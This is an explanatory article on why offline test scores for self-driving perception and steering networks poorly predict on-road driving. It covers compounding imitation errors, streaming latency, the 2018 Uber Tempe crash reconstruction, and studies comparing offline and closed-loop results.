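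Newer end-to-end models have the same weakness. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small lane-centring error that gradually takes a car off the road. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how such errors can build up into collisions. A detector in a modular stack can be affected too, because a car that brakes late sees a cyclist from a shorter distance than a careful human driver would.

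Developers can add the missing views to the training data. Tampuu and colleagues describe shifting and rotating recorded images so that the car seems to have strayed, then pairing them with the steering command that would bring it back. This has been enough to stop errors from accumulating in lane-keeping. Another method adds noise to the steering while a person drives, so that the recording includes the person's corrections, but this may be too dangerous on a real road.

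### How fast errors can compound

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on how much harm this effect can do to a system that learns by imitation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result and show how to improve on it. They divide a drive into *T* steps and give each step a cost between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. In the situations that the expert gets into, the learner chooses a different action from the expert with average probability *e*. The learner's expected total cost is then at most:

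expert's cost + *e* × *T*²

The chance that the learner makes a mistake during the drive is at most *e* × *T*. After its first mistake, it may be in a place the expert never went, where *e* no longer applies. In the worst case, it then receives the maximum penalty at every remaining step, for at most *T* steps.

For example, a network that steers 20 times a second takes 1,200 steps in a minute. If *e* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a mistake in that minute is at most 12%, and the extra cost is at most 0.12 × 1,200, or 144 steps. Over two minutes the limit is four times as high, at 576 steps. After a little over eight minutes, the limit exceeds the total number of steps, so it no longer restricts the extra cost.

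The limit is much lower if the learner has error rate *e* in the situations that its own driving leads to. Suppose also that a single mistake adds at most *u* to the total cost when the expert takes over straight afterwards. The learner's cost is then at most:

expert's cost + *u* × *e* × *T*

If *u* is 20, equivalent to one second at full cost, the extra cost over a minute is at most 2.4 steps. Doubling the length of the drive only doubles this limit.

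Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to get a low error rate in the situations a learner reaches through its own driving. The learner drives, an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. They tested this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, where a steering mistake can send the kart over the edge. The controller was linear, not a deep network, and steered from a very small version of the game image. When it trained only on laps driven by a person, more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

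These results depend on several assumptions:

- An action either matches the expert's or does not. A steering network's angle nearly always differs slightly from the driver's, so an average error in degrees cannot be used as *e*.
- The linear limit is useful only if the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. If a mistake puts the car directly in front of a lorry, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is quadratic again.
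- The guarantee for DAgger needs many rounds of training and a training objective of a convenient mathematical shape (strongly convex), which deep networks do not have.
- Both formulas give worst cases. Some problems do reach the quadratic limit, but a car that steers itself back to the middle of the lane will stay far below it.

Developers can at best use held-out recordings to estimate *e* for the situations the human driver got into. The linear limit depends on *e* for the situations the network gets into, which developers can only measure by letting it drive, at least in a simulator. According to Yang and colleagues, two recent training methods, CRAFT and PaIR-Drive, still apply a teacher's corrections to the model's own drives for this reason.

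### When misses come together

The timing of errors matters even if the car never leaves its lane. Consider two detectors that each have a recall of 90%, meaning that they find 90% of the labelled pedestrians in a set of frames. The first detector's misses are independent from frame to frame, so the chance that it misses a given pedestrian in five frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. The second detector misses the same pedestrian out of ten in every frame, so a car using it would drive towards that person as if they were not there.

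A real detector's misses in consecutive frames are usually partly correlated, because whatever hides a pedestrian in one frame, such as a dark coat or a parked van, is usually still there a twentieth of a second later. If a miss is followed by another miss 80% of the time, a detector with 90% recall misses the pedestrian in five given consecutive frames with probability 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or about 1 in 24.

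| Pattern of misses | Recall per frame | Chance of missing a pedestrian in five given frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 80% of misses followed by another | 90% | About 1 in 24 |
| All on one pedestrian in ten | 90% | 1 in 10 |

Independent misses can still produce gaps. Over a 20-second scene at 20 frames a second, the first detector has about a 0.4% chance of missing the same pedestrian in five consecutive frames. The gap would usually last a quarter of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 3.5 metres.

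How long a false detection lasts also matters. A non-existent object detected in one frame may have no effect, but one detected for a full second can make the car brake hard in front of the traffic behind it. Precision is the same whether a given number of false boxes is scattered over many scenes or concentrated in one.

### The world moves while the network computes

An ordinary held-out test waits for the detector to finish and then compares its boxes with the labels for the picture it was given. In a moving car, the scene has changed by then. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed a way to include this delay in the score:

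1. A program plays a labelled video at its original speed, here 30 frames a second.
2. The detector processes the frames it has time for and skips the others.
3. Each finished result replaces the previous one.
4. At every frame, the program compares the latest finished result with the labels for that moment, then calculates AP as usual.

A detector that needs 0.7 seconds per frame gives results that are 0.7 seconds old when they appear and about 1.4 seconds old when the next ones replace them. During those delays, a car at 50 km/h moves 10 to 19 metres, and a cyclist at 3 metres a second moves 2 to 4 metres. The car can correct for its own movement because it measures its own speed, but to correct for the cyclist's movement it has to estimate the cyclist's speed.

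Li and colleagues labelled street videos from two US cities and ran existing detectors on a single graphics card. The most accurate detector had an AP of 38.0 offline and 6.2 when the evaluation counted its processing delay. Its AP also fell from 60.5 to 11.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, the loosest they report, so strict rules on box position do not fully explain the drop.

| Method | Time per frame | AP |
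|---|---|---|
| Most accurate detector, offline | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Most accurate detector, streaming | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector, streaming | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Best single detector, streaming | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| Best single detector with better choice of frames | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The above with tracking and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The above with higher-resolution images | 93 ms | 17.8 |

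The fast detector finished each frame before the next one arrived, but it worked on such small images that it scored no better than the slow one. The best single detector was between the two in speed. Its score rose slightly when, after finishing just before a new frame was due, it waited a few milliseconds for that frame instead of starting on one that was about to be out of date.

Forecasting helped most. The software tracks each object and reports where it should be now, not where it was in the last processed frame. A simulation with unlimited graphics cards raised AP only to 20.3, because extra cards let the detector process more frames at once but do not shorten the time each frame takes.

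The numbers depend on the computer, here a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti from 2017, so a streaming score measures a detector and its hardware together. Faster detectors largely avoid the loss. According to *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), a detector that always finishes before the next frame has a simpler task, because it only has to predict the scene one frame ahead. Delays in a real car vary, however, and a detector trained to predict exactly one frame ahead can fail when processing takes longer than one frame interval (*DaDe*, 2022).

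*Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) points out that the effect of delay also depends on the surroundings, and that averaging over many videos hides this. An outdated box still fits a parked car but not a crossing cyclist. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends this way of scoring to camera-based detectors that estimate three-dimensional boxes, using recordings from nuScenes.

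Streaming tests remain open-loop, so they do not show whether the car would have braked in time.

### The Tempe crash

Perception errors can also interact badly with the software that uses the results. The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. A Volvo XC90 running experimental driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates such accidents, reconstructed what the software had recorded.

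| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Software's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between not moving and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
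| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, but the software holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |

The car's radar detected the pedestrian when she was about 107 metres away, and the software tracked an object until the impact. At about 70 km/h, the car would have needed roughly two seconds of maximum braking to stop. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, and because of two features of its design, the wrong labels led to wrong predictions.

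The software discarded an object's tracking history each time the object's label changed. It needed at least two positions to work out how an object was moving, and after each change it had only one. It also predicted paths from what objects of each class usually do. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane and treated an unknown object as stationary. It did not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, although it might have predicted such a path from a pedestrian's movement if it had kept the same label for long enough.

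A count of wrong labels doesn't show whether the label changed from frame to frame. Labeling the woman a vehicle in three consecutive frames counts as three errors, and so does labeling her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again. In Uber's software, only the second sequence erased her tracking history.

The software then held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, because Uber's engineers were worried about false alarms. It gave the operator no warning during that second. If the car could no longer avoid the collision afterwards, the design did not allow hard braking just to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit her at 63 km/h.

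Perception was only one of the causes of the crash, which happened on a route that Uber's cars had driven about 50,000 times. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. It also criticised Uber for overseeing its operators poorly and for cutting their number from two per car to one.

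After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the one-second delay. The company reran the crash in simulation with a version from September 2018, which labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her. Because engineers had updated the software after studying this crash, the simulation shows that they fixed the known fault but gives little idea of how the new version would handle a different situation.

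### How the rest of the car can absorb errors

The software around a detector can also make its errors harmless, as trackers do for short gaps in detection. Suppose a tracker keeps an object for up to four missed frames, estimating its position from its last known speed. With the first detector in the 90% example, this tracker would lose a pedestrian only after five misses in a row. If the speed estimate is wrong by 0.3 metres a second, the estimated position after four frames is only 6 centimetres off. The tracker cannot help with a pedestrian the second detector never finds, because it has nothing to track.

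A car can also tolerate errors when it has braking distance to spare. A car at 50 km/h that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop. If the detector could first report a pedestrian at 40 metres, it can miss the person for 1.4 seconds, or about 28 frames, and the car can still stop. At 70 km/h the stopping distance is about 37 metres, so only three or four missed frames would use up the margin, and the car could hit the pedestrian.

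A second sensor helps when it fails for different reasons from the first. If a camera and a lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same one only 1% of the time. But if a parked van hides a person from both, the second sensor doesn't help. Uber's car had cameras, radar and lidar, but combining them did not stop the system from changing its label for the pedestrian.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo simulated how the system would have responded in 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. It would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's software recognised the emergency. In 17 of the 20 simulations it avoided the collision, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and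 in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h.

Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result is probably optimistic. A separate British test on a closed course, with a real XC90 and a moving dummy, supports the general finding, as the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Protection against one kind of error can make another kind worse. A tracker that keeps objects through gaps in detection also keeps false ones for longer. If the software waits for a second or third detection before it reacts, it brakes less often for false objects but also brakes later for real ones. Uber's one-second delay was this kind of protection, and in Tempe it used up most of the time left before the crash.

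## Do offline errors predict failures when a steering network drives?

The software around a network can amplify or absorb its errors, so researchers have to measure how well an offline score predicts driving. They have done this mostly for steering networks, whose output goes to the wheels with no planner in between. The results below cover only steering networks, not object detectors.

### Forty-five networks in a simulator

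In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks in the CARLA simulator, varying the training data, network depth and training method. Each network received a camera image, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection", and output a steering angle. A program with full knowledge of the simulated town controlled the throttle and brake.

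All the training data came from one town. In the main online test, each network attempted 25 trips in a second town, in weather absent from the training data, and its success rate was the share of trips it completed. Codevilla and colleagues ran the offline and online tests at 11 points during each network's training, which gives up to 495 pairs of results.

They then calculated the correlation between offline error and success rate. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means all the results lie on a straight line. The figures below leave out the minus sign, since a larger error should go with a lower success rate. They dropped the half of the results with the worst offline scores. A developer would be unlikely to put those networks in a car, but dropping them usually weakens a correlation.

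| Offline score | Test images | Correlation with success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Forward camera, normal driving | 0.39 |
| Mean squared error | Forward camera, with disturbances added to the steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared error | Forward camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute error | Forward camera, normal driving | 0.61 |
| Share of images with the wrong choice of left, straight or right | Forward camera, normal driving | 0.65 |
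| Share of images where the error exceeds a set fraction of the correct angle | Forward camera, normal driving | 0.64 |

The first row shows the usual way of testing. Judging by the squared correlation, offline error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success rates there, and 59% with the side cameras.

The side cameras pointed 30 degrees to the left and right, so their images looked as if the car had turned away from its lane. The steering disturbances pushed the car off course, and the expert program steered it back. Both changes add images like those a network receives after the car has drifted.

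Codevilla and colleagues were surprised to find that the plain absolute error predicted driving at least as well as two alternatives. One gave errors more weight at higher speeds. The other added up errors over successive frames, which one would expect to help because steady errors in one direction take a car off the road.

Two of their networks had similar offline errors but drove very differently. One crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. Plots over time showed that both networks' predictions often strayed from the correct steering angle. The main visible difference was that the first network made one large error in a turn, but the error was too brief to affect the average much.

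Average accuracy can hide a weakness on bends in real recordings too. Codevilla and colleagues also scored networks that choose between accelerating, braking, turning left and turning right, using dashboard videos from the Berkeley DeepDrive dataset. The best of three networks was right on 83.3% of all images but only 50.7% of those in turns, and the worst was right on 78.0% and 32.4%. These networks never drove, so the result doesn't show whether the weakness would cause driving failures.

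Developers often need only to pick the best of a few versions. Codevilla and colleagues compared versions for six design choices, such as the amount of training data, in each of the two towns. The version with the lowest mean squared error drove best in 6 of the 12 cases. Each case had two to four versions, so picking at random would have been right in almost five cases on average. Choosing by the score in the last row of the table identified the best driver in 10 of the 12.

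These counts are rough because each success rate comes from 25 trips. For example, two networks had almost the same squared error in the second town, 0.0065 and 0.0066, but success rates of 36% and 56%, or 9 and 14 successful trips. Luck could explain part of that gap.

The online measures also agreed only partly with each other. The average distance covered towards the goal had a correlation of only 0.44 with the distance driven between violations such as collisions. A network can drive cautiously and get stuck without hitting anything, or drive recklessly and still get far. The mismatch between offline and online results therefore depends partly on which online measure a tester chooses.

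### Pass or fail in 90 scenarios

Ul Haq and colleagues counted how many dangerous drives an offline test would miss, which a correlation does not show. They studied three steering networks, Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. The networks had learned from 33,808 real dashboard images. On held-out images from the same source, their average errors were small, at about 0.9 degrees for Autumn, 1.4 for Chauffeur and 1.0 for Komanda.

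The researchers described driving scenarios in the PreScan simulator by 32 attributes, such as the type of road, the lane markings and the weather. They generated 90 scenarios, enough for every pair of attribute values to appear together at least once, and ran each network through two tests per scenario:

- Offline, the simulator produced a drive along the road and computed the correct steering angle for each image. The network failed if its average error was 2.5 degrees or more.
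- Online, the network steered the simulated car. It failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of the lane.

| Network | Passed both | Failed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Results differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

The offline test caught 36 of Autumn's 76 online failures (47%), 15 of Chauffeur's 72 (21%) and 23 of Komanda's 76 (30%).

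When the offline and online results differed, the network had almost always passed offline and failed online. Of the 76 offline failures, 74 were also online failures. In the two exceptions, the offline error was only just over the threshold, and the car stayed close enough to the lane centre only because the road was short. An offline pass was much less informative, since 150 of the 194 passes (77%) were online failures, hardly better than the 83% online failure rate over all 270 drives.

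That overall failure rate shows that the networks were weak under these conditions. The simulated scenarios included snow, rain and fog, while the networks' test recordings were sunny. With so many failures, the percentages in the last column are hard to interpret. A test that failed every scenario would have matched the online result in 80% to 84% of cases, compared with 37% to 54% for the offline test. Only 46 of the 270 drives were safe, so the study also gives little evidence of how often offline testing would reject a network that drives well.

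Ul Haq and colleagues note that halving the offline limit to 1.25 degrees changes the counts, but they still found many scenarios in which the offline and online results differed. They also compared the two measures without thresholds, by ranking the scenarios by average error and by distance from the lane centre. The rank correlation was below 0.5 for all three networks. However, they recorded every distance above 1.5 metres as 1.5 metres, so the ranking cannot distinguish moderate departures from severe ones.

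The share of failures that an offline test catches also seems to depend on the scenarios. In the first version of the study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) ran Autumn and Chauffeur through 50 random scenarios with the same thresholds. The offline test caught 24 of Chauffeur's 41 online failures, or 59%, compared with 21% in the larger study. Autumn's share barely changed (52% and 47%).

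### Can engineers know when to skip the online test?

A single simulated scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes on a desktop computer. If engineers could identify conditions in which both tests nearly always give the same result, they could skip the online test there. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for such conditions in three steps:

1. They labelled each of the 90 scenarios by whether the two results agreed. A random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, then picked out the attributes most closely linked to agreement: six for Autumn, four for Chauffeur and two for Komanda.
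2. They ran more scenarios that covered combinations of those attributes, and a rule-learning program called RIPPER turned the results into if-then rules.
3. For each rule, they ran new scenarios that met its condition, until they knew the rule's accuracy to within about 10 percentage points either way.

The whole study took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. No rule that predicted agreement between offline and online results was more than 71% accurate. The best one predicted that Chauffeur's results would agree on straight roads with a paved surface beside them. Its accuracy was 90% after the second step, based on only a few scenarios, and dropped to 71% in the third.

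The rules also differed between networks. On curved roads, Autumn's offline and online results disagreed 95% of the time, so an offline pass there was not a reliable sign that it would pass online. For Chauffeur, the rule for curved roads predicted agreement but was only 55% accurate. Chauffeur often failed both tests on curved roads because it steered badly on bends.

Even a very accurate rule for predicting when offline and online results agree would therefore not identify safe conditions, because both results may be failures.

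Ul Haq and colleagues say offline testing should be enough in one case, when a network warns the driver but does not steer. Its errors cannot build up because they do not move the car. This is reasonable, although a driver who reacts to a false warning also changes what the camera sees next. They expect their findings to apply to any network whose output feeds back into its input, but they tested only steering networks.

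### A replication with a model car

Stocco and colleagues thought the method had caused much of this disagreement. They repeated the first version of the study with two main changes.

Ul Haq and colleagues averaged the error over a whole scenario, including long stretches in which the car drove well. This average can hide the large errors just before a failure. Suppose a network's error is 1 degree for 57 seconds, then 10 degrees for 3 seconds, and the car leaves the road. The average error over the minute is (57 × 1 + 3 × 10)/60, or 1.45 degrees, which is within a limit of 2.5 degrees. Stocco and colleagues therefore scored only the last three seconds before a failure, or 63 images.

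Stocco and colleagues also scored the network on images from its own drive, whereas the original study used images from a drive by the simulator's autopilot. They labeled each image with the steering angle of the most similar training image from the same section of the track, which was divided into five.

They ran the tests with a radio-controlled Donkey Car, at up to 5 km/h, on an 11-metre loop printed on a mat, and with a simulated copy of the car and track. They trained new networks with the Autumn and Chauffeur designs on laps they had driven by hand, including some where the car recovered from near the edge. All the networks could complete normal laps. To make them fail, the researchers corrupted the camera images during the drive with 18 effects, such as blur, noise and fog, until the car left the track.

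Each network had 18 failed scenarios and 18 normal ones. Offline and online results agreed if the average error was at or above the limit in a failed scenario, or below it in a normal one.

| Network | Failures with a large offline error | Normal scenarios with a large offline error | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, simulated car | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 94% |
| Chauffeur, simulated car | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 100% |
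| Autumn, physical car | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 | 83% |
| Chauffeur, physical car | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 86% |

(For Chauffeur on the physical car, one row of the published table lists two missed failures. The paper's text and the table's own totals give none, and the figures above follow those.)

Stocco and colleagues also applied the original method, which compares whole laps, to their simulated car. It caught 7 of Autumn's 18 failures and 9 of Chauffeur's. The networks were the same, so the scoring method made a large difference. But the new method changed both the stretch of driving and the source of the labels, so it is unclear which change mattered more.

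The false alarms on the physical car came partly from differences in driving style. In one of Autumn's false alarms, the human driver had come out of a bend too fast and was correcting the car's path on a straight stretch, while the network steered straight ahead. In another, the human took a right-hand bend at a steering angle of about 10 degrees, while the network steered at about 16. In a third, the network turned left a few frames before the human did. The car drove safely each time, so the human's steering angle was not the only acceptable one.

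### Why the two studies differ

Stocco and colleagues conclude that offline results are highly correlated with real failures. Their experiment supports the narrower claim that when a steering network drove off the track, it had usually made large errors in the previous three seconds.

To find those three seconds, the researchers had to let the network drive and fail. An engineer who has only recordings does not know which images the network will meet just before a failure, and the recordings may not contain any like them. The experiment therefore shows that the errors were visible in hindsight, not that a dataset recorded beforehand would have revealed them. Stocco and colleagues treat the difference between the autopilot's images and the network's as a flaw in the original comparison, but any ordinary held-out test has this difference, because someone else was driving when the camera recorded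 the images.

Their labels also depended on having training images from the same place. Such images are easy to get on an 11-metre loop, where three seconds at top speed cover about 4 metres, more than a third of a lap. A road that is new to the network would have no matching image with a known steering angle.

The failures probably also differed in kind. Fog or heavy noise added to an image can immediately cause a large steering error. In the original study, a car could drift out of its lane even though its network had done well offline. Ul Haq and colleagues did not measure the network's error on the images it received once the car had drifted, where the error may have been much larger. If so, the two studies are compatible, because a steering network's error can be small on images from a well-driven car and large on images from its own drive.

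Stocco and colleagues also chose their scenarios so that half were failures, whereas the networks in the original study failed more than 80% of the time. They took all 18 normal scenarios for each network from a single lap without corrupted images, so the false-alarm figures come from four laps in total.

Codevilla and colleagues had already partly avoided the problem of hindsight by using side cameras to record off-centre views before any of the networks drove. With these views, the correlation between offline error and driving performance doubled. But the side views only imitate a car that has turned away from its lane, and do not include the specific mistakes of the network under test.

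### Tests on full-size cars

Tampuu, Aidla and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving*, compared offline and online results with a real Lexus on narrow gravel roads from the Rally Estonia course. Some networks used camera images and others images made from lidar data. The network steered while the car kept to 80% of the speed a person had driven on the same stretch.

The main online measure was the distance the car covered per intervention by the safety driver, who took over whenever the situation seemed dangerous. The researchers did not count interventions at intersections or because of oncoming traffic, which the networks had not learned to handle. For the offline test, they calculated each network's mean absolute error on recordings of a person driving the same road in a similar season.

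Over 17 test runs, the correlation between offline error and distance per intervention was −0.76. Networks with smaller errors needed fewer interventions.

Another offline measure did almost as well, with a correlation of −0.72, and needs no labels. It is how abruptly a network's steering angle changes from one image to the next. Successive images are nearly identical, so abrupt changes may indicate that the network's predictions are uncertain. This measure cannot be used alone, because a network that always outputs the same angle would get a perfect score. Adding the two measures together strengthened the correlation to −0.82, but the improvement over the error alone could be due to chance.

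The offline error even predicted interventions better than one of the online measures, the average distance between the car's path and a human driver's path while the network was steering. That measure had a correlation of only −0.56 with the distance driven per intervention.

These figures warrant caution because the networks received faulty input in eight of the 17 runs. The researchers had accidentally swapped the red and blue channels of the camera images in four runs, and had moved the lidar to a different place on the roof in the other four. Most of these networks did badly in both tests, which strengthens the correlation. Calculated from the published values, the correlation over the nine runs with correct input is about −0.71. It weakens to about −0.42 without the only lidar network that had trained on the test road.

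The online results also varied by chance. One lidar network needed two interventions over about 8.5 kilometres and none on the same route the next day in similar weather. Its offline error was the same for both runs, so no offline score could have predicted the difference.

Offline error can also rank networks wrongly if they learned to drive in different ways. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, tested three versions of a driving network at comma.ai, the company behind the driver-assistance software openpilot. All three used camera images to choose how sharply to turn:

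- One version learned only by imitating human drivers in recordings.
- Another learned by driving in a simulator that redraws recorded images as if the car had been in a slightly different position.
- A third learned by driving in a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from the car's movements.

The researchers measured how far each version's predicted path was from the human driver's in 1,500 held-out recordings. They then had each version steer in MetaDrive, a different simulator from those used in training. Each one started from slightly different positions and had to settle into a normal position in its lane and complete lane changes.

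| How the network learned | Average offline error | Lane-position tests passed | Lane changes passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recordings | 0.361 | 5 of 24 | 8 of 20 |
| Driving in redrawn recordings | 0.369 | 24 of 24 | 20 of 20 |
| Driving in a world model | 0.394 | 24 of 24 | 19 of 20 |

The version with the smallest offline error drove by far the worst. It had learned to match human drivers on recordings, which is what the offline test measures. The other two had been exposed to the results of their own mistakes during training and had learned to recover from them.

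The company then put the two versions trained in simulators into openpilot, where they steered real cars for 500 users over about two months while a separate program controlled the speed. Drivers took more than 40,000 trips with each version. They used the system for 48% of the distance with the version trained on redrawn recordings and 52% with the one trained in the world model. These figures show that people found both versions useful, but they don't measure safety. If comma.ai had chosen by offline error alone, it would have installed the version that failed 31 of its 44 simulator tests.

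## Which detection scores predict how well the whole car drives?

The results for steering networks do not show how well a detection score predicts driving. A detector's boxes go through a tracker and a planner, so a detection mistake may have no effect on the car or may cause a crash. The most direct evidence on detectors comes from Schreier and colleagues, who ran 16 lidar detectors in the same driving stack in CARLA.

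### Sixteen detectors in one driving stack

Schreier and colleagues trained eight designs of lidar detector for 72 hours each and kept two versions of each, one from halfway through training and one from the end. To remove very brief false detections, the tracker passed an object on only after it had appeared in four consecutive frames. A neural planner called PlanT chose the path. The simulator supplied the car's lane and the state of the traffic lights. The routes ran through heavy traffic in six simulated towns.

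The researchers measured driving by CARLA's Driving Score and by the number of collisions. The Driving Score multiplies the share of a route that the car completes by a penalty factor for collisions and traffic violations, so a car that completes 80% of its route with a penalty factor of 0.6 scores 48 out of 100. The researchers averaged both measures over the routes and calculated how strongly the detection scores correlated with them across the 16 detectors. The correlations below leave out minus signs.

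| Detection score | Correlation with Driving Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision with credit for correct headings | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Change in the end point of the planned path | 0.703 | 0.653 |
| Average precision weighted by nearness | Below 0.805 | 0.955 |

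Average precision and NDS both correlated more strongly with driving performance than the best offline steering error in Codevilla and colleagues' study, which had a correlation of 0.77. NDS probably did better than average precision partly because of its matching rule. Schreier and colleagues counted a box as correct for NDS if its centre was within 1 metre of the real one, whereas average precision required a 70% overlap. When they removed the error terms for position, size, heading and speed from NDS, its correlation with the Driving Score was still 0.82.

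Sixteen detectors are too few to show that NDS is the better predictor. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.62 to 0.95 for the correlation of 0.852, and about 0.51 to 0.93 for the correlation of 0.805. The uncertainty is larger than these intervals suggest because some of the detectors are versions of the same design and so are not independent. Both scores are still related to driving, and Schreier and colleagues recommend offline scores for rough comparisons and quick tests of ideas.

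All 16 detectors were also tested with the same planner. Another planner might depend more on accurate speeds, or brake for every false object. The simulator supplied the lanes and traffic lights, so the car could not fail by misjudging them. In a complete stack, such failures would cause additional crashes that detection scores don't reflect, which would probably weaken the correlation.

The most important limit is that the "offline" scores came from the closed-loop drives themselves, not from an independent dataset. Schreier and colleagues logged the sensor data, the true boxes and the detector's output during those drives and calculated the scores from the logs. Each detector was therefore scored on the scenes that its own driving had led to. Stocco and colleagues had the same advantage when they scored a steering network on the seconds before it left the track.

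In the experiment, cars drove worse when their detectors made more errors during the drive. This does not show that scores from a recording of someone else's driving would have ranked the detectors in the same order. The scores were also quick to calculate only because three days of simulation had already produced each detector's logs.

### Giving dangerous errors more weight

Because average precision ignores how dangerous an error is, researchers have proposed many scores that give more weight to errors that could cause a crash. Schreier and colleagues reviewed such proposals in 2023 and found no measurements showing that any of them predicted driving performance better than average precision does.

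The simplest change is to weight each object by the inverse of its distance, so that a car 10 metres away counts five times as much as one 50 metres away. This raised the correlation of average precision with collisions from 0.903 to 0.955, but lowered its correlation with the Driving Score. Schreier and colleagues explain that the weighting favours cars that drive defensively, which complete less of their routes. The best detection score therefore depends on whether a tester cares only about collisions or also about completing the route.

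Distance is also a crude measure of danger. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, criticise an earlier score that divides an error's weight by the cube of the object's distance, regardless of direction, so a car 10 metres behind counts as much as one 10 metres ahead.

The direction of a position error also matters. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, require a predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. If the back of a lorry is 20 metres ahead, a detector that puts it at 19 metres and one that puts it at 21 are both wrong by a metre, but only the second could make the planner brake too late.

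They turned these requirements into a score, later named USC (uncompromising spatial constraints). It multiplies the share of the object that the box covers by a ratio of distances. In this example, the ratio would be 1 for the box at 19 metres and about 0.95 (20/21) for the box at 21 metres. A detector could get a perfect USC score by placing every box just in front of the car, so Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, average USC with NDS, which also penalises missed and false objects.

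In the group's closed-loop simulations, the correlation with the collision rate was 0.699 for mAP, 0.806 for NDS and 0.925 for the combined score. NDS correlated more strongly than mAP, as in the CARLA experiment, but mAP's correlation was well below the 0.903 that Schreier and colleagues found. A correlation measured in one driving stack may therefore not hold in another. The researchers designed the combined score themselves, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

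In the 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues also retrained the end-to-end model SparseDrive with an extra penalty for failing to cover the nearest part of an object. Its NDS fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, but the share of its planned paths that led to a collision also fell, from 0.111% to 0.078%. A developer choosing between the two versions by NDS would therefore have rejected the one with the lower collision rate. However, the collision rates were calculated on nuScenes recordings, so the model's plans never controlled the car.

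Liao and colleagues also use a correlation to predict accidents. They assume a correlation of 0.8 between detection quality and collisions, and estimate that roadside sensors would cut collisions at a busy intersection from 5.48 to 2.67 a year. Their formula requires the variation in collision rates between detectors, but they use the chance variation in a yearly accident count, which has nothing to do with detectors. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop tests.

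### Time to collision and braking effort

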